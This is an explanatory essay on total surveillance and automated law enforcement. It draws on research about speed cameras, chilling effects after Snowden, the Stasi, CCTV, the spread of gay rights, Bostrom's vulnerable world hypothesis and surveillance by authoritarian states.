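Authorities often tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit. Ars Technica reports that most American police officers don't consider a ticket until a driver is 5 to 10 miles per hour over, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre notes that speed cameras usually allow a few miles per hour too. Similarly, *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system for calling balls and strikes, found a deliberate gap between a clear rule and how the technology enforces it.

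A fixed margin makes enforcement milder, but no more flexible. If the limit is 60 and the camera fines everyone above 65, drivers may come to treat 65 as the limit, and someone doing 66 gets a fine whatever the reason. A police officer can allow a smaller margin near a school and a larger one in an emergency.

Cameras also leave fewer offences to punish. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites research in which fixed speed cameras cut fatal and injury crashes on main city roads by 47 percent. Many drivers brake for a camera and speed up after it, which researchers call the kangaroo effect. This fits Becker's model, because they are responding to the chance of a fine on that stretch of road. If cameras covered every stretch, most drivers would probably slow down everywhere, and there would be far fewer fines than today's number of breaches suggests.

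Seattle reported 18 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists at its camera sites, and 5 percent fewer on adjacent stretches of road. These results suggest that cameras do not merely move dangerous driving to places without them, contrary to what Stross claimed about crime.

Money can make authorities less lenient. New York City pays people a quarter of the fine, about $87.50, for a three-minute video of a truck idling illegally. Hartzog and colleagues expect demands for revenue to encourage automated enforcement, and cite an article accusing American states of manipulating yellow-light times to make money from red-light cameras.

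Voters can also reject automated enforcement. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote on red-light cameras in 2015, and 59 percent of voters supported a ban. The ban ended camera enforcement, but running a red light remained illegal. *Speed Limit* (2023) suggests that it may sometimes make sense to change the law instead, by raising a speed limit that many otherwise law-abiding drivers exceed if there have been few crashes. If the limit is necessary, the paper recommends that police enforce it intensively.

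### The Watcher

Several American legal scholars have hoped that full detection would improve the law. Eugene Volokh wrote in 2002 that if traffic cameras caught lots of people and the speed limit was too low, city hall would react. Jane Bambauer argued that legislators would reconsider an irrational law if a senator's daughter was as likely to get caught as anyone else. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (Re, 2016) collects these predictions and tests them in a short story.

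In the story, a programmer gives a speech in 2031 about the Watcher, a machine that reports the perpetrator of nearly every crime. It starts operating in 2026 and at first covers only terrorism, national security threats and certain violent crimes, such as murder and rape. A week later, financial fraudsters flee the country with thousands of people's retirement savings, and the public asks whether the Watcher could have stopped them. The government promptly extends it to every crime that carries at least ten years in prison.

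People accused of lesser crimes then ask for the Watcher's records to prove their innocence. It would be hard to refuse someone like Angela Lipps, who spent nearly six months in jail before bank records cleared her. Within months, the Watcher handles thousands of queries about minor crimes, and it eventually reports almost every kind of offence. This is the most convincing part of the story, because there is a good reason for each extension and nobody has to want total surveillance.

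The Watcher posts its findings online, usually within 72 hours. On its first day, it identifies far more offenders than the police could arrest. Imprisoning them all would cost too much, and many people protest against harsh laws, as the optimists expected. But the offenders can't campaign effectively, because everyone now knows what they did. The rich and well connected ask for mercy for themselves instead of a change in the law. Employers and parents like being able to find out who takes drugs, and a television show invites viewers to vote on whether particular offenders should go to prison.

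Many offenders then stop offending because the Watcher has exposed them. As crime falls, the police can act on a larger share of the reports. The federal government waives prison for most people caught with drugs in the first two years, but it keeps or raises most penalties to deter future crimes.

Becker's model helps explain why penalties might stay high. Certain detection would allow the government to cut them. But if a harsh and certain penalty deters nearly everyone, the government rarely has to impose it, so it spends little on prisons and angers few voters.

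Re's story is a thought experiment, and Re presents its events as possible rather than inevitable. The effect of stigma would probably depend on the offence. Stigma could silence drug users if most people disapproved of them, but it would be much less effective against speeders, who would include a large share of voters and probably some elected officials. Opponents of red-light cameras in Arlington campaigned openly and won.

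Stross's figures on cannabis give Re some support, since a determined quarter of the population helped keep the law in place. But most cannabis smokers had little to fear from the law. If all 18 million had expected a penalty every time they smoked, many more of them might have voted on the issue.

The legislators in the story also invent new offences. Some states require people to register online before moving ammunition more than a mile, so that the Watcher can catch people who are planning a shooting and fail to register. Other legislators propose banning lateness for meetings and making it a crime not to brush one's teeth twice a day. The Supreme Court finally intervenes over a rule that punishes people for claiming a health tax deduction without eating enough vegetables, and restricts the Watcher to enforcing laws that serve a substantial public interest.

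Even the Watcher doesn't lead to zero tolerance. Prosecutors charge nearly everyone it reports, because the public can see every case they drop. Defendants then have little to lose by going to trial, and juries start to acquit people they know are guilty when the sentence seems too harsh. Legislatures reduce minimum sentences to persuade juries to convict, which also gives judges more room for mercy. Re concludes that total detection would take discretion away from police and prosecutors, and might give some of it to judges and juries.

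This safeguard works only for cases that reach a courtroom. A driver who gets an automatic fine and pays it never meets a jury.

### Disobedience and reform

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers what would happen if AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, enforced the law. Today, officials detect and punish only some breaches because they have limited time and attention. Superhumanly fast agents working on a large scale could discover and penalise even the most minor breaches. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, calls this "perfect enforcement", a term taken from Zittrain.

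Kolt expects this to do more harm than good. It could prevent people from resisting unjust laws through civil disobedience, which would be a serious loss if moral progress depends on some lawbreaking. It could also obstruct legal reform, because people who wanted to challenge a law might face penalties before they could make their case in court.

Public civil disobedience could survive total detection, because people who openly break an unjust law usually expect to be arrested, and the arrest can draw attention to their cause. Total detection would threaten secret disobedience much more, since acts such as hiding a fugitive work only if the authorities don't find out. A system that blocked illegal acts altogether would prevent both. According to Robohub, Hartzog said at the 2013 conference that perfect prevention was even more problematic than perfect enforcement.

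The effect on legal reform depends on when the penalty comes. People often challenge a law in court after being penalised for breaking it, so stricter enforcement could even lead to more challenges. Kolt's concern is more serious if the penalty is crippling and comes before a court hearing. If a system froze a union organiser's bank account as soon as she called an illegal strike, she might be unable to pay a lawyer by the time a court heard the case.

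Kolt also worries about AI systems that write the law. They could produce new rules faster than people could learn them, or demand precautions that no human could take. As in Stross's essay, everyone would then be guilty of something, but in this case because the rules were impossible to follow.

Kolt also worries that governments might eventually let AI agents decide which laws to enforce and against whom. Companies could order the agents they had built to ignore breaches that were good for business, and authoritarian governments could use theirs to stifle dissent. Such selective enforcement is almost the opposite of zero tolerance, and a single system could not do both at once. Which one people faced would depend on who controlled the agents and what those controllers wanted.

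### Where zero tolerance is most likely

Detection is most likely to lead to zero tolerance when responding to an offence takes almost no effort. Hartzog and colleagues ask whether an authority that automates surveillance must also automate punishment, because otherwise it may become apathetic about the extra offences it finds. That seems to have happened to the officers who switched off their plate readers. Red-light cameras avoid the problem because the system that detects the offence can also print the ticket.

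On YouTube, software both detects copyright breaches and responds to them, and Robohub reports that programs of this kind often remove legitimate videos. Harry Surden, who moderated the 2013 discussion, concluded that appealing should be as easy as getting a video taken down. If it isn't, many people will accept a wrong decision because contesting it isn't worth the effort.

Prison is expensive, and judges and juries can show mercy at trial. A government could still imprison everyone who committed a rare crime, but it would struggle to do so for a common one unless the threat of prison deterred most offenders first.

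If a large share of voters break a rule, they may vote to get rid of the cameras, as they did in Arlington. A dictatorship doesn't have to hold such a vote, but it may still choose not to punish everyone, because that would give the whole population a grievance. It might instead keep most of the records in reserve and use them to threaten anyone who causes trouble.

Petty offences are therefore more likely than serious ones to face zero tolerance, at least in a country with fair trials. A burglar has a lawyer and goes before a judge who can consider the circumstances. The woman with the chewing gum gets a $50 fine on her phone, and contesting it might take her a day off work. Hartzog and colleagues warn that the government's side of such a case is automatic, while the accused has to defend herself in her own time.

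## How do people behave when they know they are watched?

A driver who expects a fine every time she speeds will probably speed less. People who know they are watched might also stop reading about terrorism or stay away from a lawful protest, because they can't tell how the watchers will interpret it. Lawyers and social scientists call it a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful conduct because they fear surveillance or punishment.

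American courts have often doubted that chilling effects are real. In early 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance and called such fears "too speculative". A few months later, Snowden's disclosures gave researchers a way to test for these effects, because millions of people suddenly learned about existing surveillance.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Penney (2016) counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney took the subjects from a list of keywords in a Department of Homeland Security document. The articles averaged about 2.8 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.2 million afterwards, a fall of 19 percent.

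Penney also fitted separate lines to the months before and after the disclosures, because an average can hide a trend. The results depend on whether the article about Hamas is included, since it drew huge numbers of readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that article, views dropped immediately by more than 30 percent and then grew at about the same rate as before. Without it, they dropped by just under 25 percent and kept falling by about 26,000 a month. Leaving the article out was reasonable because the wars explain its peaks, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding it.

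Wikipedia's total English traffic also fell by 15 percent that June, so the disclosures could explain a drop of about 10 points. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids, hardly changed. But Penney had no true control group, because the news could reach everyone. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger.

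*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined 282 Google search terms, rated by other people for sensitivity, in eleven countries. Searches for the sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", although users in other countries did. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to normal after a few months. The data are also imperfect because, according to the economics reference site IZA World of Labor, Google doesn't fully describe its method and can't always locate users correctly.

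Both studies counted page views or searches rather than people, so they can't show whether many readers became slightly more careful, a few stopped altogether, or some moved to tools that hid what they were reading. Any effect is still striking, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and hardly anyone could have expected a penalty for it. When Penney surveyed internet users about the subjects of the articles, they rated how likely they were to avoid those subjects under government monitoring at an average of 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is below the midpoint, so the typical respondent did not expect to stop reading.

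### Newer evidence

Festic, Buchi and colleagues later ran a field experiment over time, with a representative sample, on reactions to "dataveillance", the automated collection and analysis of people's digital traces. Exposure to it made individuals less comfortable sharing opinions, seeking information and disclosing things about themselves online. But people with more total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than people with less. The experiment measured comfort, and someone can post an opinion despite feeling uneasy about it.

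Reports from activists describe larger changes. *Pushed into the Shadows* (2026), by the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights to freedom of peaceful assembly and of association, uses information from 84 states and entities, according to InDepthNews' *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide*. Groups that fear surveillance soften their criticism or work in secret. Computer Weekly reports that people also avoid certain gatherings and acquaintances, in democracies as well as under authoritarian governments. These accounts are good evidence that some people react strongly, but they don't reliably show how many do, because people who have had trouble with surveillance are more likely to have something to report.

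None of this research tested an AI that reads everything a person writes and responds to every rule they break, but economists have measured how decades of human informers affected East Germany.

### The Stasi's legacy

The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places where people already distrusted the state, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched parts of East Germany would be misleading. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) addresses this by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how closely to watch its territory, so these counties could be alike in most ways but have quite different numbers of informers. For each county, the economists used the density of informers in the rest of its district to isolate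 the part of the difference that came from the district office's strategy.

In surveys from after reunification, people's trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower where the density of informers had been one standard deviation higher, or more than a third of the average. This difference is small. If trust follows a bell curve, a random person from the less watched place would be more trusting than a random person from the more watched place about 53 times out of 100. People in the more watched places were also readier to retaliate when treated unkindly, and less interested in politics and voting. They earned 84 euros less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, partly because they had less education.

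The method assumes that the districts differed in no other way that mattered. A district with a strict Stasi office might also have had strict schools or party officials, although Lichter and colleagues found larger effects when they compared only counties that had belonged to the same province before the Nazi period. The Stasi also watched every county, so the comparison shows only the effect of having more informers. The effect of having a Stasi at all could be much larger.

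It is unclear whether machines would do the same damage. East Germans had to wonder which friend or colleague was reporting on them. A microphone in a street lamp gives nobody a reason to suspect a friend, so it might reduce trust in the state more than trust between neighbours. Bostrom's "freedom tags" would be worse in this respect, because they would record everyone the wearer met, so a friend wearing one would inform on you without choosing to.

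### Cameras and crime

Surveillance also has benefits, the best measured of which is a reduction in crime. The *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) summarises a 2019 meta-analysis of 76 evaluations of security cameras. Each evaluation compared crime before and after the cameras were installed, in places with and without them.

| Crimes or places studied | Evaluations | Estimated fall in crime |
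|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 18% |
| Car parks | 8 | 39% |
| Violent crime only | 29 | 4%, which could be chance |

This pattern fits Becker's model, since a car thief has time to consider the risk and a man in a drunken fight may not. The estimates are rough, however. Results varied widely from place to place, many of the studies were not randomised, and Gaffney and colleagues rated the quality of the meta-analysis as low. Cameras can also raise recorded crime by helping police notice more of it, which would hide part of their benefit.

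Cameras worked much better when someone was watching the live pictures. On a scale where 1 means no effect, schemes with live monitoring scored 1.17 and those that only recorded scored 1.02, which could be chance. The mere possibility of being watched seems to have affected thieves less than Bentham expected it to affect prisoners, perhaps because thieves had learned that nobody usually looked. The difference between the two kinds of scheme could also have other causes. For instance, the British evaluations had better results than average, and none of them is known to have studied cameras that only recorded.

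AI could in principle watch every camera that now only records, so it might reduce crime in places where cameras now do little. In its summary of the same meta-analysis, the Victorian Government in Australia notes that nobody had yet tested how well some newer monitoring technologies work. Monitoring also requires someone who can be sent to respond. In an older study of 13 English schemes, control room staff often had no direct line to the police. When they saw a crime in progress, they could only dial 999, where their call got no priority.

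Recordings can also clear innocent people, as bank records did for Angela Lipps. This benefit would grow as more is recorded, provided defendants could get the records. The evaluations of cameras counted crimes, so they don't measure how often footage has freed someone.

A third possible benefit is that strangers could deal with each other more easily. If you know the police will find anyone who steals from you, you can lend your bicycle to someone you have just met. The Stasi evidence suggests the opposite, but the Stasi was looking for dissidents rather than thieves. People might also become careless. Gaffney and colleagues warn that cameras can give the public false confidence and so create new opportunities for crime. If the cameras did catch every thief, that confidence would be justified, but people would be trusting the cameras rather than the stranger.

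### Does progress need secret rule-breaking?

Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle has said that under constant recording, "citizens will be on their best behavior". The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks this good behavior is the danger. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay, he and Penney argue that societies improve their rules partly because people break them.

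Schneier and Penney argue that an illegal practice can become accepted in steps, as they think same-sex relationships and cannabis both did. At first, most people consider the practice immoral. A few try it anyway and form a counterculture, which shows everyone else that it does little harm. The public comes to see it as moral, and eventually the law changes. If surveillance had stopped the first few people, the later steps could not have happened.

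In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, Moxie (2013), who develops privacy software, argues that perfect law enforcement could prevent laws from changing. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Moxie argues that if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, Minnesotans would never have seen a same-sex couple and might not have wanted to legalise same-sex marriage. Moxie thinks free speech can't make up for this, because people mostly want things they have some experience of.

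However, opinion on gay rights changed fastest after gay people stopped hiding, which counts against this argument. The share of Americans who thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. In *Moving a Mountain*, the sociologist Rosenfeld (2017) found that no other opinion in the surveys he examined had changed as much or as quickly. He argues that secrecy had helped the opponents of gay rights. Heterosexual people who didn't know any gay people had only politicians and religious leaders to go by, and almost all of these were hostile until the 1992 presidential campaign, when Bill Clinton promised to support gay rights.

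Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, asked 1,378 Americans the same questions in 2008, 2014 and 2016. When people who had known of no gay friends or relatives came to know of at least one, their probability of supporting same-sex marriage rose by more than 20 percentage points. This contact explained more of the overall change than declining religiosity or rising education did. But all the measured causes together explained only about 4 of the 13 points by which support rose.

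People may also have learned about their gay friends because they had already become more tolerant. Lewis, in *The Friends and Family Plan*, points out that if gay people come out mainly to those they expect to accept them, studies will overstate the effect of coming out. Lee and Mutz allowed for this in a second statistical model and still found an effect. Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2025), in *Coming out in America*, compared places and found that approval rose more where people had greater exposure to the gay population. A 2019 version of the study found that opinion had also changed more in states with higher AIDS rates, where gay people may have had more reason to come out.

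One could conclude that total surveillance would have reduced prejudice against gay people. If everyone's private life had become visible in 1970, millions of Americans would have discovered that they already knew and liked someone gay. Contact reduces prejudice most when people get to know each other before they learn how they differ, and many relatives and coworkers would have learned in that order.

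Schneier (2018), in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, accepts that openness eventually defeated the prejudice, but says that people first needed privacy to experiment, find each other and organise. The contact studies can't test this, because their opinion data come mostly from after gay people had organised. His claim is plausible, though, because coming out is much easier for someone who already has friends who have done it.

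The effect of exposure also depends on who finds out. A man who comes out to his sister gives her a chance to change her mind. If a police computer identifies him from his messages, the police can act while his sister still knows nothing. Some public exposure is also unlikely to persuade anyone. Schneier and Penney describe a Chinese man who lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a camera recognised him, and a large electronic billboard showed passers-by only his face, his name and a statement that he was untrustworthy.

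The argument is therefore stronger against zero tolerance than against surveillance. Imprisoning every same-sex couple would have prevented them from meeting their neighbours. If the state had known about them all but left them alone, they could still have come to dinner with the neighbours, although many might have lost jobs or families.

Cannabis is a better example for the argument, although none of these three essays cites a study of how it became accepted. Millions of Britons had smoked it without being punished, so they could compare the official warnings with their own experience. That group would probably have been much smaller if every joint had led to a penalty.

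Still, Schneier and Penney go too far when they say that chilling this kind of experiment makes progress "impossible". Women did not have to vote in secret for decades before they won the right to vote. A country can also learn from its neighbours, as long as some of them allow what it forbids. And people don't always have to approve of something before they make it legal. Same-sex marriage was legal in every American state by 2016, but only 52 percent of Americans thought homosexuality was "not wrong at all", according to Penn State's *People With Gay and Lesbian Acquaintances Tend to Support Same-sex Marriage*.

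Schneier also argues that surveillance would produce more bans, because people would see more conduct that offended them and demand laws against it. He thinks America's 1920s ban on alcohol might still be in force if the government had had modern surveillance. The evidence on gay rights suggests that seeing more of what others do can also make people more tolerant. The effect may depend on whether they are watching a friend or a stranger.

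### From partial to complete monitoring

All these studies concern monitoring that was patchy or uncertain, so their results may not hold when monitoring is certain and complete. Some effects would probably grow. A person who stops searching for something on Google can now ask a friend, and a thief can go to a street without cameras. Total surveillance would cover those alternatives too, so a modest fall in searches today might become a real fall in what people know. People living under zero tolerance would also face a fine or worse every time they broke a rule, rather than the vague worry that Wikipedia's readers faced.

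Other effects might shrink. People may get used to being watched, as the recovery in Google searches suggests, though it is hard to tell whether they stopped worrying or forgot about the news. The role of uncertainty is a bigger unknown. Schneier and Penney list it among the causes of chilling effects, along with surveillance, personalization and authority. If they are right, complete monitoring could chill lawful conduct less than partial monitoring does, as long as the rules were clear and the system made few mistakes. For example, a driver who knows the speed limit and can see the camera doesn't need to drive at half the limit.

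This would work for speeding and chewing gum, but people would have to guess what a rule against "disloyalty" prohibited, even if monitoring were complete. A student who wanted to read about a banned party for an essay couldn't know how the system would interpret the reading, so the safest choice would be to write about something else.

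## Why might people build such a regime, and could it last?

Writers on total surveillance mostly discuss two reasons people might build it: to prevent a catastrophe, such as an engineered plague, or to stay in power. These goals call for different kinds of surveillance. A ruler who fears rivals has reason to care whether a student reads about a banned party, but this is irrelevant to a government that fears only plagues.

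### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument from safety is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than careful policy.

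Bostrom's main example is an atomic bomb that anyone could make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to avoid the subject without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Eventually any bright student could have built a bomb, and some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity. Governments would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and perhaps executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because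 in the alternative, law and order break down completely.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and no one can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very varied motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if it badly hurt them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

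The argument for surveillance then has four steps:

1. Someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction with materials that are available everywhere.
2. A few people would use it whatever the punishment. If they are one in a million, there are about 8,000 of them in the world.
3. Milder measures can't stop all of them.
4. States therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who begins to prepare an attack.

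Most of the dispute is about the third step. Bostrom argues that censoring a discovery only delays its spread, because other people will make it too. Controls on materials work for uranium but would not work for glass. The threat of prison does not deter someone who is willing to die.

Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, but Bostrom estimates that even halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The reduction is so small because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. Suppose the number of attackers falls from 8,000 to 4,000. If a single attacker could kill everyone, 4,000 would be as bad as 8,000. If it took 100,000 to devastate civilization, even 8,000 would not be enough. Halving their number makes a difference only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000. If the number needed could be anything from one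 to a million, with an equal chance of falling in each of the six factors of ten, the chance that it lies in that range is log₁₀(2) ÷ 6, or about 5 percent.

Surveillance would not help with every black ball. If a new weapon let either of two superpowers win a war by striking first, watching their citizens would not stop their governments from using it. Bostrom notes that domestic control may have made wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He thinks this danger requires strong global governance, as does an engineered germ that could kill billions, because the germ could come from any country that refused to monitor its people. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

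The hypothesis also does not justify punishing minor misconduct, such as fining people for chewing gum. Bostrom writes that it favours only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. A government would need to watch nearly everyone to find and stop the few people planning such acts, but it could ignore everything else it saw.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon illustrates what such intensive surveillance could look like. Everyone wears a recording device called a "freedom tag", and AI passes anything suspicious in the recordings to human officers.

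The system is gentler than its name suggests. An officer who sees something odd can ask the wearer to explain or give a better view. Police arrest only the few who carry on after repeated warnings. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and other AI systems watch the officers for signs of abuse. These protections depend on whoever runs the system choosing to keep them.

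Bostrom describes two ways a society could arrive at such a regime. One is drift, as collecting information about people became easier and allowing it became more convenient. Hong Kong's plan to connect shopping-mall cameras to the police network is a small step of this kind, since its stated purpose is to save officers a trip. Eventually surveillance would be so nearly complete that one more small step would make it total.

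Alternatively, a shock could frighten states into building such a regime quickly. Bostrom predicts, without recommending it, that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions jailing anyone whom unreliable indicators give a more than 1 percent chance of attempting such an attack. Among people at exactly 1 percent, police would jail 99 innocent people for each plotter, which is about the same ratio. Even a good detector could easily flag that many innocent people, because plotters are so rare.

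A shock might also come too late. A laboratory could publish a paper, and a week later a blogger could explain how to turn the result into a weapon. The world might then have only days or hours to respond, but building the High-tech Panopticon would take years. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which is dangerous even if nobody intends to switch it on. But he also suggests that a careful project in calm times might keep a government from starting a more dangerous one in a panic.

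Bostrom does not say whether any of this would be desirable overall. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the possibility that it is true counts in favour of surveillance and global governance, roughly in proportion to how likely it is. He says almost nothing about the opposing arguments because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are weak.

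### Armstrong's case for being watched

Other benefits of surveillance don't depend on a black ball. In *Life in the fishbowl*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Armstrong (2013) argues that some people might even like living in a total surveillance state. In an excerpt that Gizmodo published, a person takes a short cut through a dark alley, hears drunks shouting behind them and feels safe because someone is watching. Few people would commit an assault or a burglary if they expected handcuffs within minutes.

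Armstrong also expects surveillance to protect people from those with power over them. Officials could not safely take bribes, and police officers could not safely beat suspects. A child abused by a parent, or an employee told to work illegal unpaid overtime, might be too scared to complain at the time but could do so years later with the recording as proof. The police might also need fewer powers. They can now search and question people on suspicion because they have to find out what happened. If recordings showed that, the police might only need to arrest particular people for particular offences.

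Total surveillance might help prevent some catastrophes. According to *Privacy falls freedom rises*, a short post from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Armstrong thinks countries would sign more arms control agreements because they could check that others were complying. Scientists might gain freedom too, since governments could allow dangerous research and watch for misuse instead of banning whole fields. With perfect surveillance and proper procedures, Armstrong writes, "we could avoid pandemics altogether". Because people can spread a disease before they look ill, governments would need frequent medical tests or sensors on the body as well as cameras, and a way to isolate people quickly.

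Most of these benefits depend on who can see the recordings. The employee can prove her case only if someone gives her the footage, and if the government is her employer, it may refuse. Armstrong warns that people will have to demand the benefits because governments may not provide them willingly. The essay doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the harms. *Surrendering to big brother might be the least bad option*, a separate post by Armstrong, compares surveillance with other ways of eradicating street crime, such as drugs or lobotomies that remove criminal urges. Surveillance looks fairly mild compared with those, but a society could also decide to live with some crime.

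### Objections to the argument from safety

Some critics think the apocalyptic residual is smaller or less capable than the hypothesis requires. People can do terrible damage with existing technology, but they rarely do. Perhaps such attacks are harder than they look, would-be attackers are incompetent, or ordinary policing works. People who use violence for political goals may also be open to negotiation, which would leave only those who want destruction for its own sake.

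Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. Mass destruction has so far been hard, so the absence of catastrophe is also weak evidence about what would happen if it were easy.

A second criticism is that dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better masks might stop an engineered plague without surveillance. If so, faster progress could make the world safer by bringing the antidotes sooner. But an attacker needs to release a germ only once, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone. Even if scientists invented both on the same day, the germ could spread before enough people were vaccinated. Bostrom would add that a weapon with an adequate antidote isn't a black ball by his definition, but that leaves open whether any black balls exist.

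Narrower measures could also deal with particular dangers. Bostrom suggests that instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could restrict the work to a few closely monitored companies that sell it as a service. They could also check the backgrounds of laboratory staff and track key equipment. This would affect thousands of people rather than billions. He thinks such measures are a sensible start, but that they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time. In the talk *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel (2018) looks for ways to gain more of the benefits of surveillance without more of its drawbacks.

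The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes two other measures. One is to map which technologies lead to which others, so that people could recognise a black ball before drawing it. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that inventions can't be predicted that well, and lists experts who wrongly declared things impossible. Orville Wright, for instance, said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris.

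The other measure is to oppose totalitarianism, because Ćirković thinks it creates some of the people Bostrom fears. The "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If total surveillance made people this desperate, it could increase the danger it was meant to remove.

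A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. But if the residual is one person in a million, a harsh regime could double it by driving one more person in a million to despair. On Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the number would raise the risk only slightly, by about as much as halving it would lower it. The Ye Wenjie effect is therefore a good reason to avoid cruelty, but it is probably too small to decide whether surveillance is worthwhile.

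The most serious objection is that such a regime could itself be a catastrophe. Governments have killed millions of their own citizens through massacres and famines. A world government that had to prevent every attack would first have to stay in power, which would give it a reason to hunt down dissenters as well as plotters. It might also suppress harmless inventions that could enrich its rivals, while developing dangerous weapons for itself. If it governed badly, people couldn't flee abroad, as they sometimes can from a bad national government.

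Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He and his critics disagree mainly about the size of the risks, and nobody has good estimates of them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of devastation from a black ball, and the High-tech Panopticon would prevent nine cases out of ten. It would then reduce the risk by nine percentage points. If it also created a 10 percent chance of a lasting tyranny that was equally bad, it would do slightly more harm than good, but if that chance were 5 percent, it would be worth building.

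### Staying in power

Rulers have already bought surveillance to stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reported episodes of unrest, such as protests. It found that local police in places with unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter.

The purchases also seem to have worked. Protests are more likely in good weather, so the economists compared the weather's effect in different places. Good weather increased unrest less where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Companies that won a government contract also produced about 49 percent more software products in the next two years, including products for private customers. This suggests a cycle in which unrest leads governments to fund AI, which then prevents further unrest.

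The weather method is much better than comparing places with many and few cameras, because officials don't choose the weather. But it can't fully separate the software's effect from that of other measures officials may have taken at the same time, such as recruiting informers. News reports also miss many protests, and censors may hide more of them in places with stricter control. Pei's research suggests that China relied mainly on people to prevent dissent. The two findings are compatible, since officials can use cameras to identify protesters and then send people to visit them.

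Local officials in this study responded to protests that had happened, which is a much narrower aim than detecting every deviation. A ruler who cares only about power could allow people to litter and cheat on their taxes, and could even use those offences as an excuse to arrest anyone who later joins a protest. Such a ruler therefore has more reason to combine total surveillance with selective punishment than to adopt zero tolerance.

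### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Such a regime might not last. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined why earlier totalitarian regimes ended and concluded that succession was their main weakness. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed after a leader died and the successors no longer wanted to continue in the same way. Ordinary people hardly ever overthrew a totalitarian government that was still determined to use force.

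More surveillance would not obviously fix this. It helps a ruler stop a revolt from below, but Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping made their reforms from inside their ruling parties. Khrushchev was already one of the Soviet party's most senior members when Stalin died. Deng had lost all his posts a few months before Mao died, but the Chinese party's new leaders brought him back the following year. To prevent such changes, a regime would have to know what its future leaders really believed, or its present leader would have to live much longer. Caplan thought technology might eventually make both possible, for instance by screening people's brains or genes for loyalty.

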